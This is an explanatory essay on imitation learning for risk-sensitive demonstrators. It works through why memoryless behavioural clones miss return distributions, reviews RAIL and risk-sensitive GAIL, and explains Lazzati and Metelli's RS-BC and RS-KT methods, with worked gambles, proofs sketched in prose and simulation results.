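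Prospect theory predicts such changes of mind when the reference point moves. Suppose a player of our gamble expects to win 10 and makes a plan with 10 as the reference point. Once the coin has landed, the player gets used to the result, and the reference point moves to the total they would have after playing safe. With the value function given earlier, the options score as follows:

| When | Coin | Reference point | Safe | Risky | Preferred choice |
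|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 10 | −10.9 | −8.5 | risky |
| Planning | 10 | 10 | 3.4 | 3.8 | risky |
| Playing | 0 | 4 | 0 | −1.4 | safe |
| Playing | 10 | 14 | 0 | −1.4 | safe |

Before the coin lands, the player plans to gamble whatever the result, but afterwards plays safe either way. An observer who saw only the choices could explain them with a sufficiently cautious exponential utility function. That model would predict that the player would be willing to commit to playing safe before the coin lands, but the player would refuse, because gambling still looks better then. If the reference point stayed at 10, the player would follow the plan, because a fixed reference point only gives the utility function an unusual shape.

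In prospect theory, people may also give small probabilities too much weight, which can lead them to abandon a plan even if their reference point never moves. In Nicholas Barberis's *A Model of Casino Gambling* (2012), a gambler may enter a casino planning to keep betting while winning and to leave after losing. Once inside, the same gambler may instead keep betting while losing and leave after winning.

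Suppose the gambler hopes to win five fair coin flips in a row. The chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%, but with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates it counts as about 10%, which makes the plan look attractive at the start. After four wins, the gambler needs only one more, and that 50% chance counts as about 42%. The final bet now looks worse than it did as part of the plan, so the gambler may stop. A consistent planner with the same memory would have kept to the plan.

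It therefore matters whether an imitator is trained on plans or actions. Lazzati and Metelli's participants said what they would do at totals they had not reached, so their answers are closer to plans. If Andrade and Iyer's result applies to these participants, an imitator trained on their answers would take less risk after losses than the people it was meant to copy.

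## What goes wrong when the imitator sees only the current state?

Many imitators never receive the information that Ann and Bob act on. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) is typical of current work on human demonstrations. It treats the demonstrations as state-action pairs and defines a policy as a map from the current state to a distribution over actions. These pairs omit whatever the demonstrator remembered from earlier in the episode. A good argument for this approach is that an imitator without memory can always match the demonstrator's average return.

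### The case for forgetting

However much a demonstrator remembers, some Markov policy has the same occupancy measure. Let d_t(s,a) be the probability that the demonstrator is in state s at step t and takes action a there, and let d_t(s) be the probability of being in s at all. The Markov policy is

π_t(a|s) = d_t(s,a) / d_t(s).

In each state and at each step, the imitator takes each action as often as the demonstrator does on average. In states the demonstrator never visits, the imitator can do anything.

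The proof works forwards. At the first step, the imitator and the demonstrator are equally likely to be in each state, because neither has done anything yet. Suppose this is still true at step t. The imitator is then in s and takes a with probability d_t(s) · π_t(a|s), which is d_t(s,a), the same as for the demonstrator. The probability of reaching a state s′ at the next step is

Σ d_t(s,a) P(s′|s,a),

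summed over all states and actions. This is also the same for both, because the environment's probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The match therefore carries over to step t + 1, and from there to the end of the episode.

The mean return is the sum of d_t(s,a) · r_t(s,a) over all steps, states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure d_t have the same mean return. This holds for every reward r_t that adds up over the steps, so an imitator that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure also matches their mean return, without being given the reward they care about.

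Lazzati and Metelli cite Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook for the theorem and give it as one of two reasons why most imitation methods look only for Markov policies. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits Vivek Borkar with the 1988 proof for discounted problems with general state spaces. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman give the most general version in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), which also covers problems without discounting, under a mild technical condition.

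Behavioural cloning finds this policy without any planning, because it copies how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state.

For some purposes, the average is all that matters. Suppose a company plays the gamble 10,000 times and cares only about the total. It would expect 95,000 with either Ann's policy or a clone of Ann, give or take about 650 with Ann's policy and about 610 with the clone. The company has no reason to add memory to the clone, but Ann does because she plays only once.

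### What the occupancy measure leaves out

The proof doesn't use how the demonstrator's actions depend on earlier steps. Laroche and colleagues illustrate what is lost with someone who repeats an action a fixed number of times and then stops. If the number is nine, every episode lasts ten steps. The matching policy, which by their definition can't depend on the time step either, stops with probability 1/10 at each step. Its episodes also last ten steps on average, but one in ten ends after a single step and about 35% last more than ten.

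A clock would solve that person's problem, but it wouldn't help with Ann or Bob, who always choose at the same step. Each of them plays risky half the time, so each of their clones plays risky with probability 1/2, whatever the coin paid. Two people with opposite habits produce the same clone:

| | Ann | Clone | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Probability of 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
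| Probability of 10 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of 14 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of 20 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Mean return | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| CVaR at level 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| CVaR at level 3/4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Average square root | 2.909 | 2.785 | 2.661 |

Every figure for the clone is halfway between Ann's and Bob's. Ann could have produced half of its episodes, and Bob the other half. Its Wasserstein distance from each of them is therefore 2.5, half the distance between Ann and Bob.

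Laroche and colleagues prove that the matching policy can produce every episode the demonstrator can. It may also produce episodes the demonstrator cannot. Ann, for example, plays so that she never finishes with less than 4, but her clone finishes with nothing in one round out of eight.

Imitating a person who decides each morning whether to play safe or risky all day, and who picks each option half the time, would produce the same clone. So would training on a data set that mixes the choices of a very cautious player with those of a risk-neutral one.

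By Ann's own standard, the clone does worse than a player who ignores her demonstrations and always plays safe. To her, the clone is as good as a guaranteed 7.76, which is 0.70 less than her own policy. Always playing safe falls only 0.22 short of her policy, and no player without memory can do better. The clone loses the other 0.48 because it copies how often she gambles but not when.

The split is different for Bob. Measured by his CVaR at level 0.75, he loses 1.0 with the clone and 0.67 by always playing safe, so two thirds of his loss is unavoidable without a memory. An engineer who knew either person's attitude to risk but couldn't give the imitator a memory would do better to plan a Markov policy for that attitude than to clone the person's choices.

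If the actions are amounts, a clone can even favour an amount the person never chooses. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies* starts, for simplicity, with policies that choose actions from a bell curve. Suppose Ann staked nothing when behind and 10 when ahead, equally often. A bell curve fitted to her choices would be centred on 5.

### Two assumptions about the demonstrator

*What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?* (Muni, Derman et al., 2025) argues that behavioural economics contradicts two assumptions of standard imitation learning methods: that demonstrators maximise their average return, and that their policies are Markov, meaning they depend only on the current state. People are sensitive to risk and draw on past experience, so standard methods can't reproduce every policy that is optimal for a risk-sensitive person.

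Cloning goes wrong because of the second assumption. Someone with a strongly cautious exponential utility function breaks the first assumption but not the second. They play safe every time in the gamble, and a clone copies them perfectly. Cloning doesn't assume any particular goal, so it can copy a cautious demonstrator as easily as a risk-neutral one, provided the state contains everything the demonstrator acts on.

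The first assumption matters more for methods that infer a reward and then plan with it. If such a method correctly infers the payments of a cautious exponential player but plans as if the player were risk-neutral, the imitator will play risky every time.

### Why more demonstrations don't help

A clone's probability of playing risky is typically within about 5 percentage points of one half with 100 recorded rounds, and within half a point with 10,000. The clone's distance from Ann's return distribution is 2.5 in both cases.

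In fact, the distance is exactly 2.5 for every Markov policy in this gamble. If an imitator plays risky with probability q, the distance from Ann is

2.5q + 2.5(1 − q) = 2.5.

The first term comes from gambling when Ann would play safe, and the second from playing safe when she would gamble. Any change to q reduces one error and increases the other by the same amount. The same is true for Bob, with the terms reversed.

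The training results might not reveal the problem. A clone that predicts Ann's choices from s alone is right half the time, however much data it has, and an engineer could easily conclude that she chooses at random. (Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same plateau, with ordinary cloning hardly improving between 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations.)

Lazzati and Metelli prove that an imitator can face this kind of barrier after only three steps. Their example has rewards of at most 1 per step:

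1. From the starting state, chance leads to one of two states, each with probability 1/2. There is no reward yet.
2. One of these states pays 1 and the other pays 0. Both lead to the same third state.
3. In the third state, the player can take a reward of 1 or decline it.

The demonstrator takes the last reward only if the previous state paid 0, so it always finishes with exactly 1. A Markov imitator that declines the last reward with probability q finishes with 0 with probability q/2, 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 with probability (1 − q)/2. Its distance from the demonstrator is q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is 0.5 for every q.

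This demonstrator is rather strange. Nobody whose utility rises with the return would decline a free point, although someone who wanted to avoid all variance might, like the player in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's coin-flip example. But the barrier also arises with behaviour people might want to copy. Ann and Bob both have sensible reasons for what they do, and if we divide the payments in their gamble by 10 to put them on the same scale, the barrier is still 0.25.

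A Markov imitator's unavoidable error can also grow with the length of the episode. Suppose an episode contains 100 copies of the three-step problem, and the demonstrator always earns exactly 1 point from each, for a total of 100. The closest Markov imitator takes the optional reward in half of the copies, chosen in advance. Its total is off by about 4 points on average because it can't correct for luck. This error grows with the square root of the number of copies, so it gets larger in points but smaller as a share of the total.

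### When the odds change

The guarantee on the average applies only to the environment in which the demonstrator was recorded. Suppose the coin now pays 10 with probability 0.9. Ann's square-root utility leads her to make the same choice as before at each total, so she now plays risky 90% of the time. The old clone still plays risky half the time:

| | Coin | Choice in s | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
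| Ann | 9 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.9 | 13.9 |
| Old clone | 9 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 | 13.5 |

The difference of 0.4 is small because the average payoffs of safe and risky differ by only 1. If risky paid 0 or 100 and a demonstrator with Ann's habits still chose it only when ahead, the difference would be 18.4.

A clone trained on new demonstrations would play risky 90% of the time and again average 13.9. Its distance from Ann's return distribution would be 0.9, compared with 2.5 for the old clone. Ann is now nearly always ahead, so forgetting the coin matters less. Cloning without memory does the most harm when the forgotten fact varies a lot between episodes.

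Causal inference researchers call the coin a confounder because it influences both Ann's choice and her final total. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a clone matches the demonstrator's performance if there are no unobserved confounders. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In the original gamble, the clone matches Ann's mean total despite the hidden coin, because that mean is the sum of the two payments' means, but it doesn't match her average square root, which depends on which payments occur together.

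A partial view of the hidden fact doesn't restore the guarantee. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) considers demonstrators who act on something the imitator can see only through an imperfect signal, if at all. According to the paper, a clone that uses the signal may predict well in training and still be brittle when the signal or the hidden process changes.

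Suppose a light in s comes on 90% of the time if the coin paid 10, and 10% of the time if it paid 0. With a fair coin, a clone that sees the light learns to play risky 90% of the time when it is on and 10% when it is off. If the coin again pays 10 with probability 0.9, then it has paid 10 in half of the cases where the light is off. Ann would gamble in half of those cases, but the clone would still gamble in only 10% of them. The clone's average return is 13.76, which is closer to Ann's than the old clone's was but still too low.

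### RAIL and the worst episodes

Before researchers connected the problem with memory, they noticed that an imitator's bad outcomes could be worse than its demonstrator's. They were working with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains the imitator's policy, a neural network, against a second network called the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the imitator's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. The policy improves by making its pairs harder to distinguish, which brings its occupancy measure closer to the demonstrator's.

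Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, compared 250 episodes from GAIL imitators with 250 from their demonstrators on simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Very bad episodes were more common among the imitators. The researchers wanted to prevent such failures in applications like robotic surgery, so they added a penalty to GAIL's objective:

GAIL's objective + λ · (CVaR of the episode's cost).

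The imitator has no access to the demonstrator's real costs, so RAIL calculates an episode's cost from the discriminator's output. The weight λ was between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the task.

To test the result, they used the real rewards. The table gives the average return over the worst tenth of episodes, with the sign of their costs reversed so that higher is better:

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
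|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL improved on GAIL in all five tasks. However, each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the worst tenth is only five episodes. GAIL also did better than the demonstrator on Walker already.

These results show that RAIL makes an imitator safer, but that is different from copying the demonstrator's attitude to risk. Its worst episodes were 39% better than the demonstrator's on Hopper and 71% better on Walker. Santara and colleagues say they reduce risk whatever the demonstrator's preferences are.

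RAIL couldn't have distinguished Ann from Bob, because the only information its objective uses about a demonstrator is how often each state-action pair occurs. These frequencies are identical for Ann and Bob, so RAIL would train the same imitator for both.

### Matching the demonstrator's tail

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) made the same criticism in more general terms in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They pointed out that RAIL compares the imitator's bad episodes with the demonstrator's average ones, and so takes no account of the demonstrator's risk. They also used the same GAIL code but didn't find such poor results in the worst episodes.

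Their own method maximizes the imitator's mean return while requiring its CVaR to be at least as good as the demonstrator's. Since the true reward is unknown, the method trains the imitator against the reward function that makes it look worst compared with the demonstrator.

They justified the new method with a theorem about occupancy measures. If the imitator's occupancy measure is within a Wasserstein distance δ of the demonstrator's, their CVaRs at level α can still differ by δ/α or more. At level 0.05, a small mismatch could therefore become 20 times as large in the tail. A close enough match would not solve the problem for demonstrators with a memory, although the theorem suggests it would, since the bound falls to zero with δ. Ann and her clone have the same occupancy measure, so δ is zero, but their CVaRs at level 1/4 are 4 and 2.

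Lacotte and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with added randomness. In CartPole, the player keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. One fifth of the time, the researchers gave pushes to one side a random force, from zero to eight times the usual. The average return over the worst 30% of episodes was 294 for the demonstrator, 109 for GAIL, 163 for RAIL and 208 for the new method. In Pendulum, where the player swings up a weight, none of the imitators performed nearly as well as the demonstrator. Across the tasks, the new method's advantage on the risk-sensitive measures became statistically significant only when the researchers averaged each algorithm's ten best policies from late in training.

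### Did the demonstrators have a memory?

Both papers define a policy as a function of the current state, and both use trained policies, not people, as demonstrators. Santara and colleagues took theirs from Ho and Ermon, who had trained neural networks to maximise the average reward. Lacotte and colleagues trained their Hopper and Walker demonstrators on the standard, deterministic versions of the tasks and added noise to the costs afterwards, so these demonstrators had never encountered the risks that the imitators were supposed to handle in the same way.

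Only the CartPole and Pendulum demonstrators had learned an attitude to risk, from an algorithm that takes CVaR into account. The best policy for such a goal generally depends on the running total, but by the paper's definition these demonstrators couldn't use it. (In CartPole, which pays one point for every step the pole stays up, the running total is just the number of steps so far, so a clock would have been enough.)

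None of the nine experiments could therefore show what happens when a Markov imitator copies someone with a memory. If the demonstrator is Markov, the formula d_t(s,a)/d_t(s) recovers the demonstrator's policy, as Laroche and colleagues prove. An imitator that matched the occupancy measure perfectly would then also match the whole return distribution, including the worst episodes. The poor tails these researchers observed must have come from imperfect matching, which better training or more data can reduce.

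With Ann or Bob as the demonstrator, the difficulty would have been obvious. Suppose a Markov imitator knows all the payments and solves Lacotte and colleagues' problem exactly, with the highest mean return for which the CVaR is at least as good as the demonstrator's. The solution depends on the level at which it compares them:

| CVaR level | Imitator of Ann | Imitator of Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | always safe | always risky |
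| 1/2 | always risky | always risky |
| 3/4 | always risky | no Markov policy qualifies |

At level 1/4, Ann's imitator has to avoid finishing with nothing, so it never gambles. At level 1/2, it always gambles, because that gives a higher mean than Ann's and a CVaR of 5, compared with her 4. For Bob at level 3/4, always playing safe gives the highest CVaR of any Markov policy, but that is still lower than Bob's.

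Lazzati and Metelli object both to matching CVaR at a single level and to restricting the imitator to Markov policies. To play the gamble as Ann does, an imitator would need both memory of the coin and a stricter objective. With memory alone, and a CVaR requirement only at level 1/2, it would still gamble every time, because doing so meets the requirement and no policy has a higher mean.

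## How can behavioural cloning be given the right memory?

Some robotics researchers already assume that human demonstrators use memory. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls demonstrators "inevitably non-Markovian", because people draw on earlier actions and observations, hidden preferences and other unrecorded factors even when they try not to. An imitator can't remember all of that, but if it only has to match the demonstrator's return distribution, the running total is all it needs to remember besides the state and the time step.

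Lazzati and Metelli (ICLR 2026) call this aim return distribution matching. They assume at first that the reward is known, and look for the policy whose return distribution has the smallest Wasserstein distance from the demonstrator's. A small distance keeps the mean and CVaR close to the demonstrator's. It also limits the error in the variance, which is at most 4Hε if the distance is ε and an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1.

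### Averaging within each running total

Ordinary cloning averages a person's choices over every occasion on which they were in the same state at the same step. Lazzati and Metelli instead average only over occasions with the same running total as well. Let P_t(s, y, a) be the probability that the demonstrator is in state s at step t with a running total of y and takes action a, and let P_t(s, y) be the probability of being there with that total at all. The imitator's policy is

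π_t(a|s, y) = P_t(s, y, a) / P_t(s, y).

This policy has exactly the demonstrator's return distribution, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis's argument about memory already implied. The proof works forwards in time, like the proof that a memoryless clone matches the occupancy measure, but it tracks the state and the total together.

The imitator and the demonstrator start in the same state with a total of 0. If the imitator is as likely as the demonstrator to be in each state with each total y at step t, the averaging makes it as likely to take each action there too. The probabilities of the reward r and the next state depend only on the state and the action, and the new total is y + r, so the two are also equally likely to be in any given state with any given total at step t + 1. The running total at the end of the episode is the return, so both have the same distribution of returns.

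The demonstrator doesn't have to act optimally, or even stick to a plan. This is an advantage over planning for a person's supposed utility function, which gives the right distribution only if the person follows that function.

Ann's choices depend only on her total, so averaging her choices at each total reproduces her policy. Unlike the memoryless clone, the resulting policy still matches hers exactly if the coin's chance of paying 10 changes to 90%.

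### The same returns from different choices

The match is less complete for someone who uses other memories. Suppose Carl plays a version of the gamble that starts with two coin flips, each paying 0 or 5. He plays safe if he has won neither flip and risky if he has won both. If he has won only the second, he plays risky because he thinks he is on a winning streak. If he has won only the first, he plays safe.

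Carl's total is 5 in both of the last two cases. The imitator can't tell them apart, so at a total of 5 it plays risky half the time. It still has Carl's return distribution, because gambling after earning 5 points leads to the same possible returns whichever flip earned them. But in individual games, it may gamble where Carl wouldn't.

The difference shows up if the return is calculated with another reward. Suppose that after the game, the winnings from the second flip turn out to be worthless:

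| Return without the second flip | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Imitator | 1/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 3/16 |

The imitator is half as likely as Carl to end with nothing and one and a half times as likely to end with 15, but both still average 7. Their averages agree under every reward because the imitator takes each action in each state as often as Carl does. Their whole distributions are guaranteed to agree only under the reward used to calculate the running total.

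The imitator can also go wrong if the odds change. If the first flip becomes much more likely to pay than the second, most totals of 5 will come from the first flip, and Carl will usually play safe at 5. But the imitator will still gamble half the time.

In the more extreme case of "Deal or No Deal", the running total is always 0, so averaging within each total is the same as ordinary cloning. In principle, a clone that saw only the current round, prizes and offer could match the distribution of contestants' winnings exactly. But it would need to remember Frank's earlier luck to predict what he will do next.

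### Counting choices

The formula contains probabilities, which an imitator has to estimate from recorded episodes. Lazzati and Metelli propose two ways of doing this. The simpler one, RS-BC (risk-sensitive behaviour cloning), works as follows:

1. Round every reward to the nearest multiple of a small number θ.
2. Go through the recorded episodes and calculate the rounded running total before each action.
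3. For each combination of step, state and rounded total, count how often the demonstrator took each action.
4. When acting, keep track of the rounded total and choose each action as often as the demonstrator did in the same combination. If the combination never occurred in the recordings, choose an action at random, with equal probabilities.

Suppose we record 20 of Ann's games, and she is behind in 11 and ahead in 9. Ordinary cloning pools her 11 safe choices and 9 risky ones in s, so its clone gambles 45% of the time. RS-BC separates the 11 games in which she was behind and played safe from the 9 in which she was ahead and gambled. It copies her perfectly once the recordings include both outcomes of the coin, which happens within 10 games 99.8% of the time.

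RS-BC doesn't need a model of the environment. It doesn't need a formula for the reward either, if the recordings include the reward received at each step. But the reward must be the right one. If an engineer left out the coin's payment, every total in s would be 0 and RS-BC would produce the ordinary clone.

RS-BC also can't predict what Ann would do at a total she has never had. If the coin suddenly paid 7, the imitator would choose between safe and risky at random.

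### Why round the total?

Like a planner, an imitator may face too many exact totals, because every history can have its own. With S states, A actions and H steps, there can be up to (SA)^(H−1) different totals before the last step. With 50 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, that is almost 4 billion, and few would appear more than once in the recordings.

Rounding reduces the number of possible totals to order H/θ. In the same example with θ = 0.05, there are at most 81 totals before the last step. Storing the whole policy takes memory of order SAH · H/θ, or about 100,000 numbers in this example.

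Rounding adds an error of at most Hθ in Wasserstein distance. It changes each reward by at most θ/2, and so changes the return of any episode by at most Hθ/2. If returns are calculated with the rounded rewards, the lemma applies and the imitator matches the demonstrator exactly. Going back to the real rewards can shift the demonstrator's distribution by up to Hθ/2 and the imitator's by up to another Hθ/2. With 5 steps and θ = 0.05, the total error is at most 0.25, on returns that range from 0 to 5.

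A smaller θ reduces this error but spreads the recordings over more combinations, so each count contains fewer examples. This is why RS-BC can need a lot of data. To guarantee a distance of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have a number of demonstrations that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, like

S · H⁶ · ln(1/δ) · (A + ln(1/δ)) / ε³.

The main factors come from the number of action frequencies to estimate and the accuracy each one needs. Keeping the rounding error below ε requires θ to be about ε/H, which gives about H²/ε totals at each step, or SH³/ε combinations of state, step and total over the whole episode. Each combination has A action frequencies to estimate. A mistaken choice can change the return by up to H, so the frequencies must be accurate to about ε/H, which adds a factor of H²/ε². The last factor of H comes from adding up the errors over all the steps.

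For comparison, the best general bound for ordinary imitation grows as SAH³/ε². Lazzati and Metelli suspect the extra 1/ε is unavoidable, because it comes from the number of totals, but think H⁶ may be too high.

### Working backwards from the returns

The second method, RS-KT (risk-sensitive imitation with known transition), is for cases where the imitator knows the environment's probabilities. It estimates the demonstrator's return distribution using only the return of each demonstration, then calculates a policy whose returns would come closest to that distribution.

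Ann's game is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the imitator plays risky with probability p when it is behind and q when it is ahead. Its return distribution is then:

| Return | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p/4 | (1 − p)/2 | (p + q)/4 | (1 − q)/2 | q/4 |

Ann returns 4 in half of her games, which is possible only if p is 0. She never returns 14, so q must be 1. Someone who knew the rules of the game could therefore work out all of her choices from her final scores alone.

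In larger problems, RS-KT uses a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the probabilities P_t(s, y, a) that the imitator will be in state s with total y at step t and take action a. They have to meet two conditions:

- The imitator starts in the starting state with a total of 0.
- At every later step, the probability of being in a state with a certain total equals the probability of arriving there from the step before, given the environment's probabilities and the rounded rewards.

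The unknowns at the last step determine the imitator's return distribution. The program minimises the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and the estimated one. This distance is a sum of absolute differences between the two cumulative distributions. The program replaces each absolute difference with a new unknown that must be at least as large as the difference in either direction, which makes the objective and constraints linear. Dividing P_t(s, y, a) by P_t(s, y) gives the policy, as before.

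Without the running total, this calculation would probably be harder, even though the imitator would have fewer policies to choose from. If a memoryless imitator gambles with probability q₁ at one step and q₂ at a later one, it gambles at both with probability q₁q₂, and a linear program can't contain products of unknowns. Reliable methods also exist for convex problems, a broader class than linear programs, but Lazzati and Metelli suspect that finding the closest memoryless (Markov) policy isn't a convex problem either.

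RS-KT needs far fewer demonstrations in large problems, because it estimates only one curve. By a standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the probability that a cumulative curve estimated from N samples is anywhere off by more than x is at most 2e^(−2Nx²). The returns range over a width of at most H, so an error of x in height is an error of at most Hx in area. The program finds a policy that is at least as close to the estimate as the averaged policy from the lemma. Its distance from the demonstrator is therefore at most about 2Hx, plus the rounding error. It follows that the number of demonstrations needed grows only like

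(H²/ε²) · ln(1/δ).

The numbers of states and actions don't appear. By contrast, the number of demonstrations that any method needs for ordinary imitation grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even if the method is given the environment's probabilities.

Even in a tiny problem with 2 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, the two guarantees require very different numbers of demonstrations. For a distance of at most 0.5 with 95% probability, the constants in the proofs give about 3,000 demonstrations for RS-KT and about 300 billion for RS-BC. These are worst cases, and RS-BC does much better in practice.

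RS-KT is efficient because it ignores how the demonstrator earned each return. If a river road and a toll road take equally long, RS-KT may choose the toll road even if the driver it imitates always takes the river road. RS-BC would take the river road, because it copies the driver's choices. RS-KT also needs to know the reward everywhere, including for actions the demonstrator never took.

### Why Wasserstein distance?

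Total variation, another common way to compare distributions, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome, so it ranges from 0 to 1. It does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If an imitator of Ann returned 4.01 whenever she returned 4, the total variation distance would be 0.5 and the Wasserstein distance would be 0.005. If it returned 400 instead, the total variation distance would still be 0.5.

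Lazzati and Metelli prove that matching a return distribution in total variation can require exponentially many demonstrations, even for an imitator that knows the environment and the reward. In their example, the demonstrator moves at random among S − 1 states until the last step, so there are (S − 1)^(H−1) equally likely histories. The demonstrator then makes a final choice, which can differ for every history and follows no pattern. The rewards are different powers of ten, so every combination of history and final choice produces a different return.

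An imitator can only guess the final choice after a history it hasn't seen. If there are K histories and K − 1 demonstrations, the chance that a particular history is missing is (1 − 1/K)^(K−1), which is more than 1/e, or about 37%. The expected total variation distance is therefore at least 1/(2e), about 0.18. With 11 states and 10 steps, this bound still holds after almost a billion demonstrations.

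The same problem is trivial when error is measured in Wasserstein distance. With 11 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the final choice changes the return by less than 10⁻²²⁰, so an imitator can guess it with almost no effect on the return. For anyone who cares about returns, it isn't worth collecting a billion demonstrations to get that choice right. The example also shows that copying every choice of a demonstrator who may use the whole history can require exponentially many demonstrations, which is a good reason to decide in advance what the imitator should remember.

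### Simulations

Lazzati and Metelli compared their methods with ordinary behavioural cloning and with MIMIC-MD, an existing method that is given the environment's probabilities but produces a Markov policy. For each setting, they generated 50 random problems, each with a random demonstrator. They trained every method on 20 to 10,000 demonstrations and repeated this with three sets of recordings per problem.

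The smallest problems had 2 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, and the demonstrators' choices depended on the whole history. With θ = 0.05, the average Wasserstein distances were:

| Demonstrations | RS-BC | RS-KT | Ordinary cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| 300 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

RS-BC's error kept falling, while MIMIC-MD's levelled off at the same value as ordinary cloning's, so information about the environment didn't make up for the missing memory.

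The size of the advantage depended on the setting. These are the errors with 10,000 demonstrations:

| Setting | RS-BC | RS-KT | Ordinary cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 5 steps | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| The same, with Markov demonstrators | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| The same, with θ = 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 |
| 2 states, 20 steps | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.151 |
| 50 states, 5 steps | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
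| 300 states, 5 steps | 0.166 | not run | 0.174 |

Markov demonstrators don't use the running total, and ordinary cloning was slightly better at imitating them. The difference was larger with little data. After 20 demonstrations, the errors were 0.085 for ordinary cloning and 0.102 for RS-BC, which had spread the same few examples over more combinations. But in these small problems, including an unnecessary memory did much less harm than leaving out a needed one, so an engineer who has plenty of recordings and doesn't know whether a demonstrator uses the total should probably include it.

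Coarse rounding hurt RS-KT much more than RS-BC. When θ is 0.5, rewards of 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.5, so RS-KT treats an action that yields 0.3 as equal to one that yields 0.7. RS-BC still copies how often the demonstrator took each action, and loses only some of its memory. At worst, its memory is useless and it does about as well as an ordinary clone. Rounding also explains most of RS-KT's disadvantage in the other small problems. With rewards that needed no rounding, both methods reached 0.004 in the problems with 2 states and 5 steps.

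RS-KT should have its greatest advantage on the 300-state problems. Solving the linear program would have taken too long, so the researchers measured only the first half of the method, the estimate of the demonstrator's return distribution. The estimate's error fell from 0.169 with 20 demonstrations to 0.043 with 300 and 0.008 with 10,000. The finished policy's error would be at most about twice as large. RS-BC's error stayed between 0.165 and 0.169 throughout.

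Lazzati and Metelli take this as confirmation that RS-BC struggles when there are many states, but a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. With 10,000 demonstrations, the 300-state problems averaged about 33 visits to each state at each step. The 50-state problems averaged only 20 with 1,000 demonstrations, yet their errors were 0.016 for RS-BC and 0.024 for ordinary cloning. One possible reason is that the demonstrators' choices were calculated from the numbers assigned to past states, which go up to 299 in the larger problems and only 49 in the smaller ones. Small differences in the past may therefore have had a much larger effect on the demonstrators' choices in the larger problems.

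The demonstrators also had no goals. Each one multiplied its history by a random matrix to get its action probabilities, so none was consistently cautious or bold. The simulations show that the methods can copy an arbitrary dependence on the past, as the lemma guarantees, but they don't show how much memory matters for people who care about risk. It could easily matter more for them than it did in the simulations. An error of 0.068 is about 1.4% of the largest possible return in those problems, while a memoryless clone's distance from Ann is 12.5% of the largest return in hers. The results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.058 for ordinary cloning across the 50 problems, so forgetting must have been almost harmless in some of them.

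### If the reward is unknown

An imitator that doesn't know the demonstrator's reward can't calculate the running total of reward. It could try to match the return distribution under every possible reward, but some rewards give every possible episode a different return. To match the distribution under such a reward, the imitator would have to produce every episode exactly as often as the demonstrator does.

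Lazzati and Metelli prove that approximate matching needs surprisingly few demonstrations. The number that is enough to estimate the demonstrator's return distribution to within ε under every reward grows, apart from logarithmic factors, like

(S · A · H³ / ε²) · ln(1/δ).

After rounding, each of the SAH rewards can take about 1/θ values, so there are about (1/θ)^(SAH) possible reward functions. The chance of a bad estimate for any one of them falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed for all the estimates to be good at once therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of reward functions, which is about SAH · ln(1/θ). In the problem with 2 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, about 10,000 demonstrations are enough for an error of at most 0.5 with 95% probability.

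The demonstrations therefore contain enough information, but it isn't clear how to use it. If the imitator knows the environment's probabilities and can find the policy that best fits all the estimated distributions, that policy is within 2ε of the demonstrator under every reward. Lazzati and Metelli assume this policy can be found, but give no efficient method for finding it. Their linear program doesn't help, because no single running total is right for every reward. The search has to cover all history-dependent policies instead.

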